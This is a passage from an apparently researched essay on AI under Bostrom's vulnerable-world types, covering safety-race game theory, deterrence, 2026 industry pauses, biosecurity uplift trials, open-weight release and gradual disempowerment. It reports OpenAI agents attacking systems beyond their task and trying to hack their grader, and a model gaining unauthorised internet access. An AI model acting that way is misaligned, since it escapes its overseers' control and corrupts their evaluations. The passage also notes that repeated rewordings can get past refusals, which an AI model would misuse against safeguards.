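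Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Suppose one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and beating a rival that would have succeeded is worth s × e. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case its project is now ε more likely to end in disaster. The gain and the loss are equal when

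s = µ / (e × n)

If this is greater than 1, every team takes complete precautions. Otherwise, safety falls as the number of teams increases, as enmity between them grows, or as skill matters less.

In another version, every team knows the others' capabilities. The second team can win only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's, where Δ is the leader's advantage in capability over the second team. The leader therefore sets its own safety at Δ/e, or at 1 if Δ/e is more than 1. This is the highest level that gives the second team no reason to overtake it. For example, if enmity (e) is 1 and the advantage (Δ) is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. If it chose 0.6, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.1. That would give the second team almost a 10 per cent chance of success, while losing would give it nothing.

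In the remaining version, each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take the largest risks because they need them most. A team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1.

### Why knowing more makes the race more dangerous

For example, two teams might have an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2. If neither team knows its own or the other's capability, the formula gives s = 2/(1 × 2) = 1, so there is no risk. If each knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is one in three. If both know both capabilities, the chance is 5/12, or about 42 per cent. The table compares this case with three variations, using the paper's formulas.

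| | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Enmity reduced to 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Five teams instead of two** | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| **Maximum capability reduced to 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, the risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own, because a team that does not know it is behind has less reason to gamble. Teams that know only their own capability are usually safer than teams that know everyone's, but this order can reverse when enmity (e) and the importance of skill (µ) are both low. With two teams and both e and µ at 0.5, the risk is 78 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 67 per cent if each knows both.

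In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real developers were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now know much more about where they stand. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). In this respect, the race has moved toward the more dangerous versions of the model.

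The paper warns that secrecy can undermine trust and make agreements harder to reach, so secrecy is not necessarily the solution. Rivals who want to stop racing must be able to check that the others have stopped too, so information that raises the risk during a race may also be needed to end it.

The race in this model is also a coordination failure. In all three versions the most capable team wins, just as it would if everyone took complete precautions, so racing adds danger without changing the winner. In the example where both teams know everything, each team's average payoff is 0.29, compared with 0.5 if both were perfectly safe. Both would therefore accept a binding safety agreement before they learned their positions. Once they know their positions, the weaker team has no reason to sign if enmity is 1, because it gets nothing either way. If enmity is any lower, the weaker team would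 gain from the agreement too.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that there is a single winner, that the danger rises exactly as fast as a team cuts precautions, and that no team can learn from a small accident. The percentages are therefore not forecasts. The more robust results are that fierce rivalry and large rewards for cutting corners make a race more dangerous. Extra competitors do not always raise the risk. When skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the risk by making a weak winner less likely.

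### When AI makes attack pay

AI could also create a type 2a vulnerability without an accident, by giving states a reason to attack one another. For example, it could threaten the weapons that survive a first strike by making it easier to pick out the faint signals of missile submarines and mobile launchers in enormous amounts of sensor data. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), a RAND Corporation paper, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn warned that even modest progress in AI could weaken nuclear stability by 2040. They were also concerned about what adversaries believe AI can do.

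AI could also give states a reason to attack first if it offered lasting dominance. Suppose a state expects its rival to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and use it to dominate everyone else permanently. The state's best chance to prevent this is to attack before the rival finishes. As in the first-strike game, the decision depends on how the harm from attacking compares with the harm from being the victim. If the state would suffer 10 units of harm from bombing the rival's data centers and 100 from permanent subjection, a successful attack would be worthwhile once subjection seemed more than 10 per cent likely.

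In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose turning this danger into a deterrent. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project. They could begin with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, escalate to physical strikes on data centers. Since every state expects this, none has much to gain from trying. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that sabotage is easy enough that MAIM already describes the situation. Their suggestions for keeping it stable include making the steps of escalation clear and building data centers away from cities.

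MAIM would leave the semi-anarchic default condition in place but is meant to change the incentives within it, as secure nuclear forces did. One important difference weakens the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power could wait until after an attack to retaliate, but under MAIM a state must act before its rival succeeds, based on an estimate of how close the rival is. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), the RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr also doubted that the arrangement would be stable.

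Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states cannot see a rival's progress clearly enough. Counting chips and data centers would miss a breakthrough in algorithms. A state could then overlook a real bid for dominance or attack a harmless project. Suppose that one AI project in 50 is a bid for dominance, and that intelligence agencies flag 90 per cent of these but also 5 per cent of the harmless projects. Only about 27 per cent of the flagged projects would be bids for dominance. If each flag could lead to an attack on a nuclear power, deterrence might itself be a type 2a vulnerability.

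### The case for racing

The usual argument for racing is that someone will build powerful AI anyway and it matters who does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that building AI safely is possible. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

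A lead can also allow more caution. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a healthy American lead would give the country room to get safety right. The model supports this. When all capabilities are known and enmity is 1, the risk of disaster falls from 80 per cent with a lead of 0.2 to 20 per cent with a lead of 0.8. But a lead helps only if the leader uses it to improve safety, and the effort to gain it may push rivals to hurry as well.

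Amodei says that competition can also improve safety, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He tells people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to mention this to the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that although leading gives a company more influence on others, it also speeds up the field.

The model can represent the effect of a "Race to the Top", though neither Amodei nor the original paper uses it this way. Suppose better safety attracts enough talent to win back half the points a team loses by being safer. This has the same effect as doubling the importance of skill. In the example with two fully informed teams, the risk of disaster falls from 42 to 23 per cent. The pressure to cut corners disappears only if safety doesn't set a team back in the race at all. Amodei likewise describes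 the commercial race to the bottom as "very real".

### Does racing defeat its own purpose?

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the assumptions behind racing are also reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals have a strong reason to attack before anyone obtains it. Losing control of a system that powerful would also be a catastrophe for the winner. They add that superintelligence could give whoever controlled it enough power to undermine liberal democracy, so a government could lose the political system it was racing to protect.

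Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, so each would prefer to hold back if it were confident that the other would. Whether this is right depends largely on how likely the winner is to lose control. The table gives illustrative payoffs for one state. It assumes that the present balance is worth 50, winning and keeping control 100, and a disaster or the rival's dominance 0. If both race, each is equally likely to win, and r is the chance that the winner loses control.

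| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 50 | 0 |
| **Race** | 100 × (1 − r) | 50 × (1 − r) |

If r is 20 per cent, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both states race and end up with 40 instead of 50, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If r is 60 per cent, racing against a rival that holds back is worth only 40, less than the 50 from holding back too, so a state that trusts its rival will hold back. It will still race if it expects the rival to, because racing is then worth 20 and holding back is worth nothing. With these payoffs, mutual restraint becomes stable once r exceeds 50 per cent, but for a state that values the present balance at 80, the threshold is 20 per cent.

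This explains much of the disagreement. People who expect to keep control of AI see a prize worth racing for, while people who don't expect to keep it see a shared danger. Both games fit the definition of type 2a, but the trust dilemma is easier to solve because reassurance can work. Evidence that AI is hard to control could make an agreement more likely, provided both governments believed it.

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), also question how much a state would gain by winning. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.) They doubt that winning would let a state dominate the losers completely, and they argue that racing makes nuclear instability more likely and safety research less effective. They think cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, can deliver most of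 the benefits at much lower risk.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what "leading in AI" would mean. A slightly better model does not automatically give a country military dominance, which also depends on factories, energy, minerals and alliances. If AI became powerful enough to make these irrelevant, Bauschard sees little reason to assume the United States would still control it.

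These arguments weaken the case for racing, but AI races still fit type 2a because a government that wrongly expects victory to bring lasting dominance will neglect safety to win.

### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 the leading American companies slowed down several times without waiting for their rivals. In August, Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and the "OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models).

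According to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), a swarm of OpenAI's agents in this incident attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Even that would be less than 1 per cent of a year's world GDP, far below Bostrom's benchmark. The case for type 2a therefore depends on more capable systems, and Amodei expects the potential damage to keep growing with capability unless developers add the necessary safeguards.

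OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. On 30 November, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The company said the delay was to improve security and alignment, meaning how closely the model's aims match what people intend.

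The pauses show that AI companies can resist the incentive to race. Anthropic's pause is stronger evidence of this than OpenAI's, which followed incidents or warnings that also threatened the company itself. Amodei says no incident prompted Anthropic's. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post adds that Anthropic is making other sacrifices, including moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

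Still, a company can pause for six weeks without abandoning the race. When all capabilities are known in the model, the leader uses its advantage to be safer, but only up to the point where the second team would overtake it. A short delay by a company with a lead of a few months fits this pattern. A company that kept working on safety while a competitor passed it would be stronger evidence against the type 2a reading.

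The delay may also have done little to slow AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because research continues during it. The estimate comes from a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Lifland thinks it is slightly too low.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future AI more capable. This slows recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors. Lifland predicts that if Anthropic kept this rule throughout a period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei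 proposes as law, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

Some critics consider these steps far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first compared Amodei's plan to slowing to 50 km/h, but changed this to 85 after seeing the 14-day figure. He thinks the only safe choice is to stop the car.

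### Binding the rivals

The companies' own proposals are better evidence of a coordination problem than their pauses are. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). In November the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits for the whole industry, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). A week later OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies may have other motives for seeking rules, such as burdening smaller competitors, but developers in a type 2a race would be expected to ask for restrictions that also bind their rivals.

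Agreeing on what to limit is hard. Pachocki proposes using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. It is easy to calculate, but later training can make a model much more capable at practical tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that OpenAI would discover how hard it is to slow the technology at all, let alone to get every leading developer to agree on a method.

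Restraining a race among American companies does not require global governance, because the US government can bind them all, but so far it has mostly relied on promises. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of major AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence at the White House. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord includes internal monitoring, outside reviews and oversight by company boards but creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala, in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

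Amodei wants legislation that would let the government block the training or release of dangerous models. It would also require companies to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. These evaluators could help rivals trust each other, since companies are more likely to hold back if someone independent can confirm that the others are doing so. In September, Amodei noted that some forms of coordination between companies face legal obstacles and need government support.

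However, national law cannot bind foreign rivals. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure, but he says that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Using that whole lead for safety work would give the United States at most about a year, the low end of his range, unless export controls on chips lengthened the lead or China slowed down too.

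Lifland expects that making AI safe will take many years of slower development, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would have the United States pause research first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing. This policy is more cautious than Amodei's, but it makes the same exception for a rival that will not stop.

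There are some early steps toward an agreement. Amodei welcomes American efforts to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for common measurements and reporting rules across countries. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in November 2026 that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

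If states face a trust dilemma, better reporting may be enough to sustain an agreement, because it could reduce the fear that a rival is secretly rushing ahead. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement would also need inspections and penalties, which powerful states have rarely accepted when their security is at stake.

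## AI that helps small groups do great harm: the type 1 case

AI could create a type 1 vulnerability in two ways. It could be the weapon itself, if a few people could direct AI agents to do devastating damage, most plausibly through computer networks. It could also make another weapon accessible by supplying skills that most people lack. Bostrom puts DNA synthesis machines among the technologies that make other weapons accessible, and Nielsen quotes Bostrom's advice to think twice before speeding up such "enabling technologies".

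Most of the evidence concerns biology, where AI would help people do the harm. If only a few hundred specialists could make a pathogen that could kill billions, it might do no harm for decades. A model that taught everyone else to make it could bring about Bostrom's "moderately easy bio-doom". The pathogen and the model could together make the world vulnerable, even if neither did so alone.

### What has to go wrong

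For a biological attack of this kind to happen, someone in the apocalyptic residual must attempt it, the model must supply the skill they lack, they must be able to obtain the materials and equipment, and the safeguards against misuse must fail.

These conditions make an attack possible, but a type 1 vulnerability requires devastation to be extremely likely. To illustrate how large the difference can be, suppose that 100 groups try to make such a pathogen and that, without AI, each has a one in 10,000 chance of success.

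| AI multiplies each group's chance by | Chance per group | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1.4 | 0.014% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 0.04% | 4% |
| 70 | 0.7% | 50% |
| 230 | 2.3% | 90% |

Quadrupling a small risk to billions of lives would be very serious, but disaster would still not be the default. The result depends heavily on each group's initial chance of success, which nobody knows. If that chance were one in 100, at least one group would succeed 63 per cent of the time without AI, and 98 per cent of the time if AI quadrupled each group's chance. AI might also lead more groups to try, because more people would think they could succeed.

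### Trials with novices

Researchers test the first condition with uplift studies, which compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists two early studies from 2024 that found no significant effect. One compared 15 teams playing attackers, and the other was an Anthropic trial with 30 experts. Anthropic's 2025 tests, however, found an uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the weaker Sonnet 4.

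The effect can be larger for work at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of difficult biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026). Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices were not using the models' full ability.

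This is strong evidence that models can supply knowledge, but weaker evidence that they can help people make weapons, because answering a hard question about an experiment is easier than performing it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested hands-on laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks that together model the making of a virus, using a harmless stand-in. All of them had the internet, and about half also had the leading models of the time, with safety filters switched off.

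Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Participants succeeded most often at growing cells, which 69 per cent managed with AI and 55 per cent without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed, and a larger share of them completed each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

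So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that it had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of completing the central tasks.

The trial also differs from Bostrom's bio-doom scenario. Participants worked alone for at most 156 hours, whereas a group of five working full time for a year would have about 10,000. The group could also include someone with a biology degree, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, suggests that people with basic university training may gain more from AI than complete novices. In other ways the trial was easier than the scenario, because Hong and colleagues provided a fully equipped laboratory and nobody had to combine the separate tasks into one project.

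Bad advice from the models caused some of the failures. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, studied the participants' notebooks and AI conversations for one of the central tasks. Of the 60 people with AI who requested materials, only 29 had a plan that could have worked in the end, and 12 of those 29 (41 per cent) succeeded.

If all 60 participants had had a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since those who settled on a workable plan may also have been more capable. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes, so they think a new trial could well show a larger effect.

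Misuse also requires manual skill. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a technique by watching it. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, warn against relying on inexperience for protection, because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. This is a judgment from experience, but one trial result supports it. More than half of the people without AI managed to grow cells, which was supposed to be hard without a teacher.

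Automation could eventually make manual skill less important. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that OpenAI's tests of its latest model include measuring how much of a simulated laboratory workflow it can carry out on its own.

### Cyberattacks

In a cyberattack, AI can do the work as well as give advice, so it comes closer to being the weapon. But the evidence is less controlled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by experts from many countries, bases its account of how attackers use AI mainly on incident reports and threat intelligence. It concludes that AI has helped make attacks faster and larger, mostly by speeding up existing methods. AI's effect on the number of attacks is unknown, because an apparent rise could also come from better detection.

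These findings date from February 2026, and AI agents have improved since then. The swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked systems nobody had asked them to attack suggests that such work may now need little human direction. Still, a cyberattack would have to do extraordinary damage to meet Bostrom's economic benchmark, because people can usually repair software and restore data in far less than a decade. An attack that cut off electricity, water or food over large areas for months could more plausibly cause devastation.

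### Safeguards and release decisions

In 2025 several developers strengthened their safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes three of these decisions. OpenAI treated GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as "High capability" models, though it said it had no definitive evidence that they were. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter AI Safety Level 3 on similar grounds. Google DeepMind added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model triggered an early warning for chemical and biological risk.

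The report is similarly cautious. It notes that one model beat 94 per cent of specialists at troubleshooting virology experiments, but also that some experts consider equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures serious obstacles for novices. Better evidence is hard to get because a realistic test of weapons development could break the law or reveal dangerous information.

It is also unclear how well the safeguards work. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting information with both peaceful and harmful uses. But only 11 per cent of participants used Claude Opus 4, so this result is weak evidence about the stricter protections.

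Release decisions became more restrictive in 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that in June Anthropic released its Fable model with safeguards but withheld Mythos 5, the version without them, because of the cyber risk. The US government then restricted Fable. The Center noted that Fable could also pose a national security risk if users can easily get around its safeguards. A week before the release, President Trump had signed an executive order asking companies to give the government new models 30 days before their general release.

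*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models on 30 November. The pause is separate from the delay in training its next model and will last until the company's filters against misuse improve. It suggests that a leading developer doubts its safeguards are keeping up, but it does not show that the models could help anyone devastate civilization.

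Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases that Anthropic blocked, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. Such research can also have peaceful purposes, so the cases do not establish that anyone meant harm, but they suggest that developers should worry about trained scientists as well as novices.

### Models that anyone can download

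Filters and release pauses work only while a developer controls its model. A developer that publishes the weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned, gives up this control. Like drawing a ball from Bostrom's urn, the release cannot be undone. The developer cannot recall the copies, see how people use them or add a filter later.

Attackers can run an open model offline, and IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* adds that misuse is harder to trace. Training a model to refuse gives limited protection. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection's first open model refuses or deflects 88.9 per cent of harmful requests, the highest rate among the open models that best combine caution with helpfulness. If each rewording of a request had an independent 11.1 per cent chance of getting through, the chance that at least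 one of twenty attempts would succeed is about 90 per cent.

Attackers can also retrain the model. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that retraining an open model for a few hundred dollars made it far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. Developers would need ways to remove dangerous knowledge so that attackers couldn't easily restore it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists this as a research goal, so nobody should rely on it yet.

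The best open models are some months behind the best closed ones, so a dangerous ability that first appears behind a company's filters may be available without filters within a year. Anthropic's pause can give the world time to prepare, but probably not much.

There is still a good case for open release. Outside researchers can examine open models closely, hospitals can run them without sending patient data to a company, and no small group of companies decides who may use them. The last point should matter to anyone worried that Bostrom's remedies would concentrate power. Most AI tools for biology are already open, and many are useful for medicine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that overly broad restrictions could slow the spread of defensive technology.

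Developers can also argue that a release's marginal risk, the danger it adds to what is already available, is small. Before releasing Beam, Reflection compared novices who used it with novices who used Kimi K3, another open model. The trial was small and involved no laboratory work, so it could not rule out much. The argument is reasonable for a single release but weaker for a long series, because small increases compound. If each of ten releases makes attackers 10 per cent more capable than the one before, together they multiply attackers' capability by 2.6.

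Keeping a system closed may not protect it for long either. Some developers of specialized biology tools withhold part of the design to prevent misuse. The AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether AI agents can reconstruct such tools from limited public information. If they can, withholding it will achieve little.

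### Nielsen's argument about aligned AI

Nielsen argues that even an AI that did exactly what its users wanted could be catastrophic. He uses "recipes for ruin" to mean simple, immensely destructive procedures that are almost impossible to govern. In a later talk, he argues that a superintelligence would make such recipes easier to find, whether or not people lost control of it.

The argument starts from the fact that a deep understanding of nature can be used for both good and ill. Quantum mechanics contributed to modern materials, medicine and computers, but also to nuclear weapons, and Nielsen thinks people could not have had the benefits without the danger. People will want AI that uncovers deep truths about nature. Someone must then decide which truths are too dangerous for it to reveal, and armies, open-source groups and people who value knowledge for its own sake will not all accept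 the same limits.

Nielsen adds that "understand reality as deeply as possible" is a much clearer goal than any set of limits, so unrestricted systems will be easier to build than safe ones. Developers can also use AI safety techniques to build less safe AI. He concludes that much work on alignment speeds up dangerous capabilities without making the world less vulnerable to them.

Nielsen is right that an AI's loyalty to its user does not protect anyone else when the user is an attacker. But his argument assumes that recipes for ruin exist, which is the main difference between the vulnerable and friendly world hypotheses. AI could make humanity draw from the urn much faster, but that would be dangerous in Nielsen's sense only if the urn contained black balls.

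One reply is that developers could give AI a broader aim, such as refusing to develop anything that human institutions cannot yet handle. Leo Szilard foresaw the nuclear chain reaction years before anyone produced one, and a superintelligence should be better at such forecasts. But this approach would work only if every sufficiently capable AI had the same aim, which is hard to ensure if anyone can download and retrain such an AI.

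A more common reply is that AI speeds up defense too. Amodei expects the same AI systems to be among the best tools against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. This argument is most convincing for software, because a model that can find a weakness for an attacker can also find it for a defender, who may repair it first. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that even in software, defenders of critical systems need reliable tools, while attackers can tolerate failures.

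The reply is weaker for biology. AI might design a vaccine in days, but people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it while the disease spread. Defense would therefore depend more on preparations before an attack, such as stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks and screening DNA orders.

Nielsen suggests studying an "AI danger tax", similar to a carbon tax, as one way to make markets take more account of safety. He admits that future harms are harder to deal with than present ones.

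### A trend towards type 1

Nothing in the evidence on biology or cyberattacks suggests that AI has already created a type 1 vulnerability, in which devastation is "extremely likely" by default. In the laboratory trial, about 5 per cent of novices with AI completed the central tasks, even with equipment and materials provided, and novices with AI did no better than novices without AI.

There is good evidence of a trend towards a type 1 vulnerability. Trials in 2024 found that AI had no significant effect on performance, while later ones found that it improved performance by two and a half to four times on some tasks. These studies used different tasks, so their figures are not directly comparable. But newer models no longer make some of the mistakes that held novices back in the laboratory, and open models are only months behind the leading ones.

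The trend could still stop short of a type 1 vulnerability if materials remain hard to get. Even with perfect advice, an attacker would need a laboratory, and companies that make DNA can refuse dangerous orders. However, Gounder describes gaps in the screening of DNA orders, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents outperformed the median expert on a test of evading it. Governments and suppliers can still tighten screening after an open model's weights are public, when it is too late to tighten the model's own safeguards.

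## Gradual loss of human influence and hidden flaws in AI: the type 2b and type 0 cases

In gradual disempowerment, people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state because AI does more and more of the work that used to require them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) developed the concept in *Position*, in contrast to scenarios of sudden AI takeover. They argue that the loss could become practically irreversible even if AI improved only in small steps. Of Bostrom's types, gradual disempowerment most resembles type 2b.

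### How people could lose influence

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people for two reasons. People have explicit means of control, such as voting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people in order to function, which gives even a selfish government or company some reason to keep people healthy and reasonably content. AI that replaces people could weaken both reasons.

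A company might first give its employees' work to AI because AI is cheaper. Later it might hand over its managers' decisions too, so that it can act faster than rivals that wait for human approval. People would then earn less and have less say in what companies produce.

In culture, AI could produce a growing share of what people read and watch, and learn to exploit their psychological weaknesses. In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, a researcher who doubts the overall argument, praises the point that cultures have until now had to keep their members productive, and therefore alive. If AI does the work, harming its followers will no longer put an ideology at an economic disadvantage.

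A government that gets its revenue from AI companies and runs its offices with AI needs its citizens less. Politicians may still pass the laws while AI advises on them, drafts them and interprets them. Economic and political losses can also reinforce each other, since people with less money have less political influence, and a government that needs them less is less likely to protect their incomes.

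*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, describes the problem at the scale of a single conversation. In "situational disempowerment", reliance on AI leaves someone with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgments that are not really their own. Merely following an AI's advice does not count. The study links these cases to the larger process through competition, because teams of people and AI may drive out people who work without AI if their work is cheaper, even if it fits human values less well.

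### Many actors and small harms

Gradual loss of human influence involves many actors. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, with no single agent or event behind it. The actors also have ordinary incentives. A company that automates keeps all the savings, while everyone shares the loss of human influence, much as everyone shares the warming from one person's emissions.

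It is less clear whether each act of automation does harm. A ton of carbon dioxide warms the planet a little whatever other people do, but replacing an accountant with software may harm only the accountant, and it makes accounting cheaper for everyone else. It threatens human influence only if most employers do the same and people find no other source of income and power. Automation is therefore "slightly damaging" only when it is widespread, so counting it as type 2b stretches the definition.

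Although millions of organizations can use AI, only a few companies can build the most capable systems. Governments could therefore regulate those companies, as they did the producers of ozone-depleting chemicals. Governments might require AI developers to ensure that people can review and reverse the decisions of an AI that runs a company or a public agency. Models that anyone can download and modify would make such rules harder to enforce.

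### Can a prosperous world be devastated?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a gradual disempowerment in which people remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilization. No one need die, and world GDP might grow faster than ever, so this outcome would not meet either of Bostrom's benchmarks for devastation.

The loss of human influence would count only if it were "at least as bad" as those disasters. Kulveit and colleagues consider permanent disempowerment an existential catastrophe, and anyone who agrees will presumably think it worse than either disaster. Someone who cares mainly about health and comfort may not see it as a catastrophe.

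The judgment also depends on whether people could recover their influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* rates human agency from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence). A low score amounts to permanent disempowerment only if people have no realistic way to raise it again. A society that fell to 0.2 but could return to 0.8 within a generation would have a serious problem, but it would not be permanently disempowered. The paper adds that dependence on AI does not necessarily lead to disempowerment.

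A harsher version of gradual loss of influence could meet the ordinary threshold. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* models a pathway in which AI displaces people from paid work until they cannot afford what they need to survive. If more than about 1.2 billion people died as a result, the deaths alone would meet that threshold.

### Who would own the wealth?

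Davidson accepts that human wages may disappear but doubts that humanity as a whole would lose its economic power. If AIs earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs earn wages, competition among them may push those wages down to the cost of the computing they run on, leaving them almost nothing to save. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50 per cent.

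Some invented figures illustrate the dispute. Suppose AIs control 5 per cent of the world's wealth, people control the rest, and both earn 10 per cent a year on what they have. AIs reinvest everything they earn, but people spend half of what they earn, so human wealth grows by only 5 per cent a year. AIs would then control half of all wealth after about 63 years. A 50 per cent tax on AI income would slow the growth of AI wealth to 5 per cent as well, so the AIs' share would never rise.

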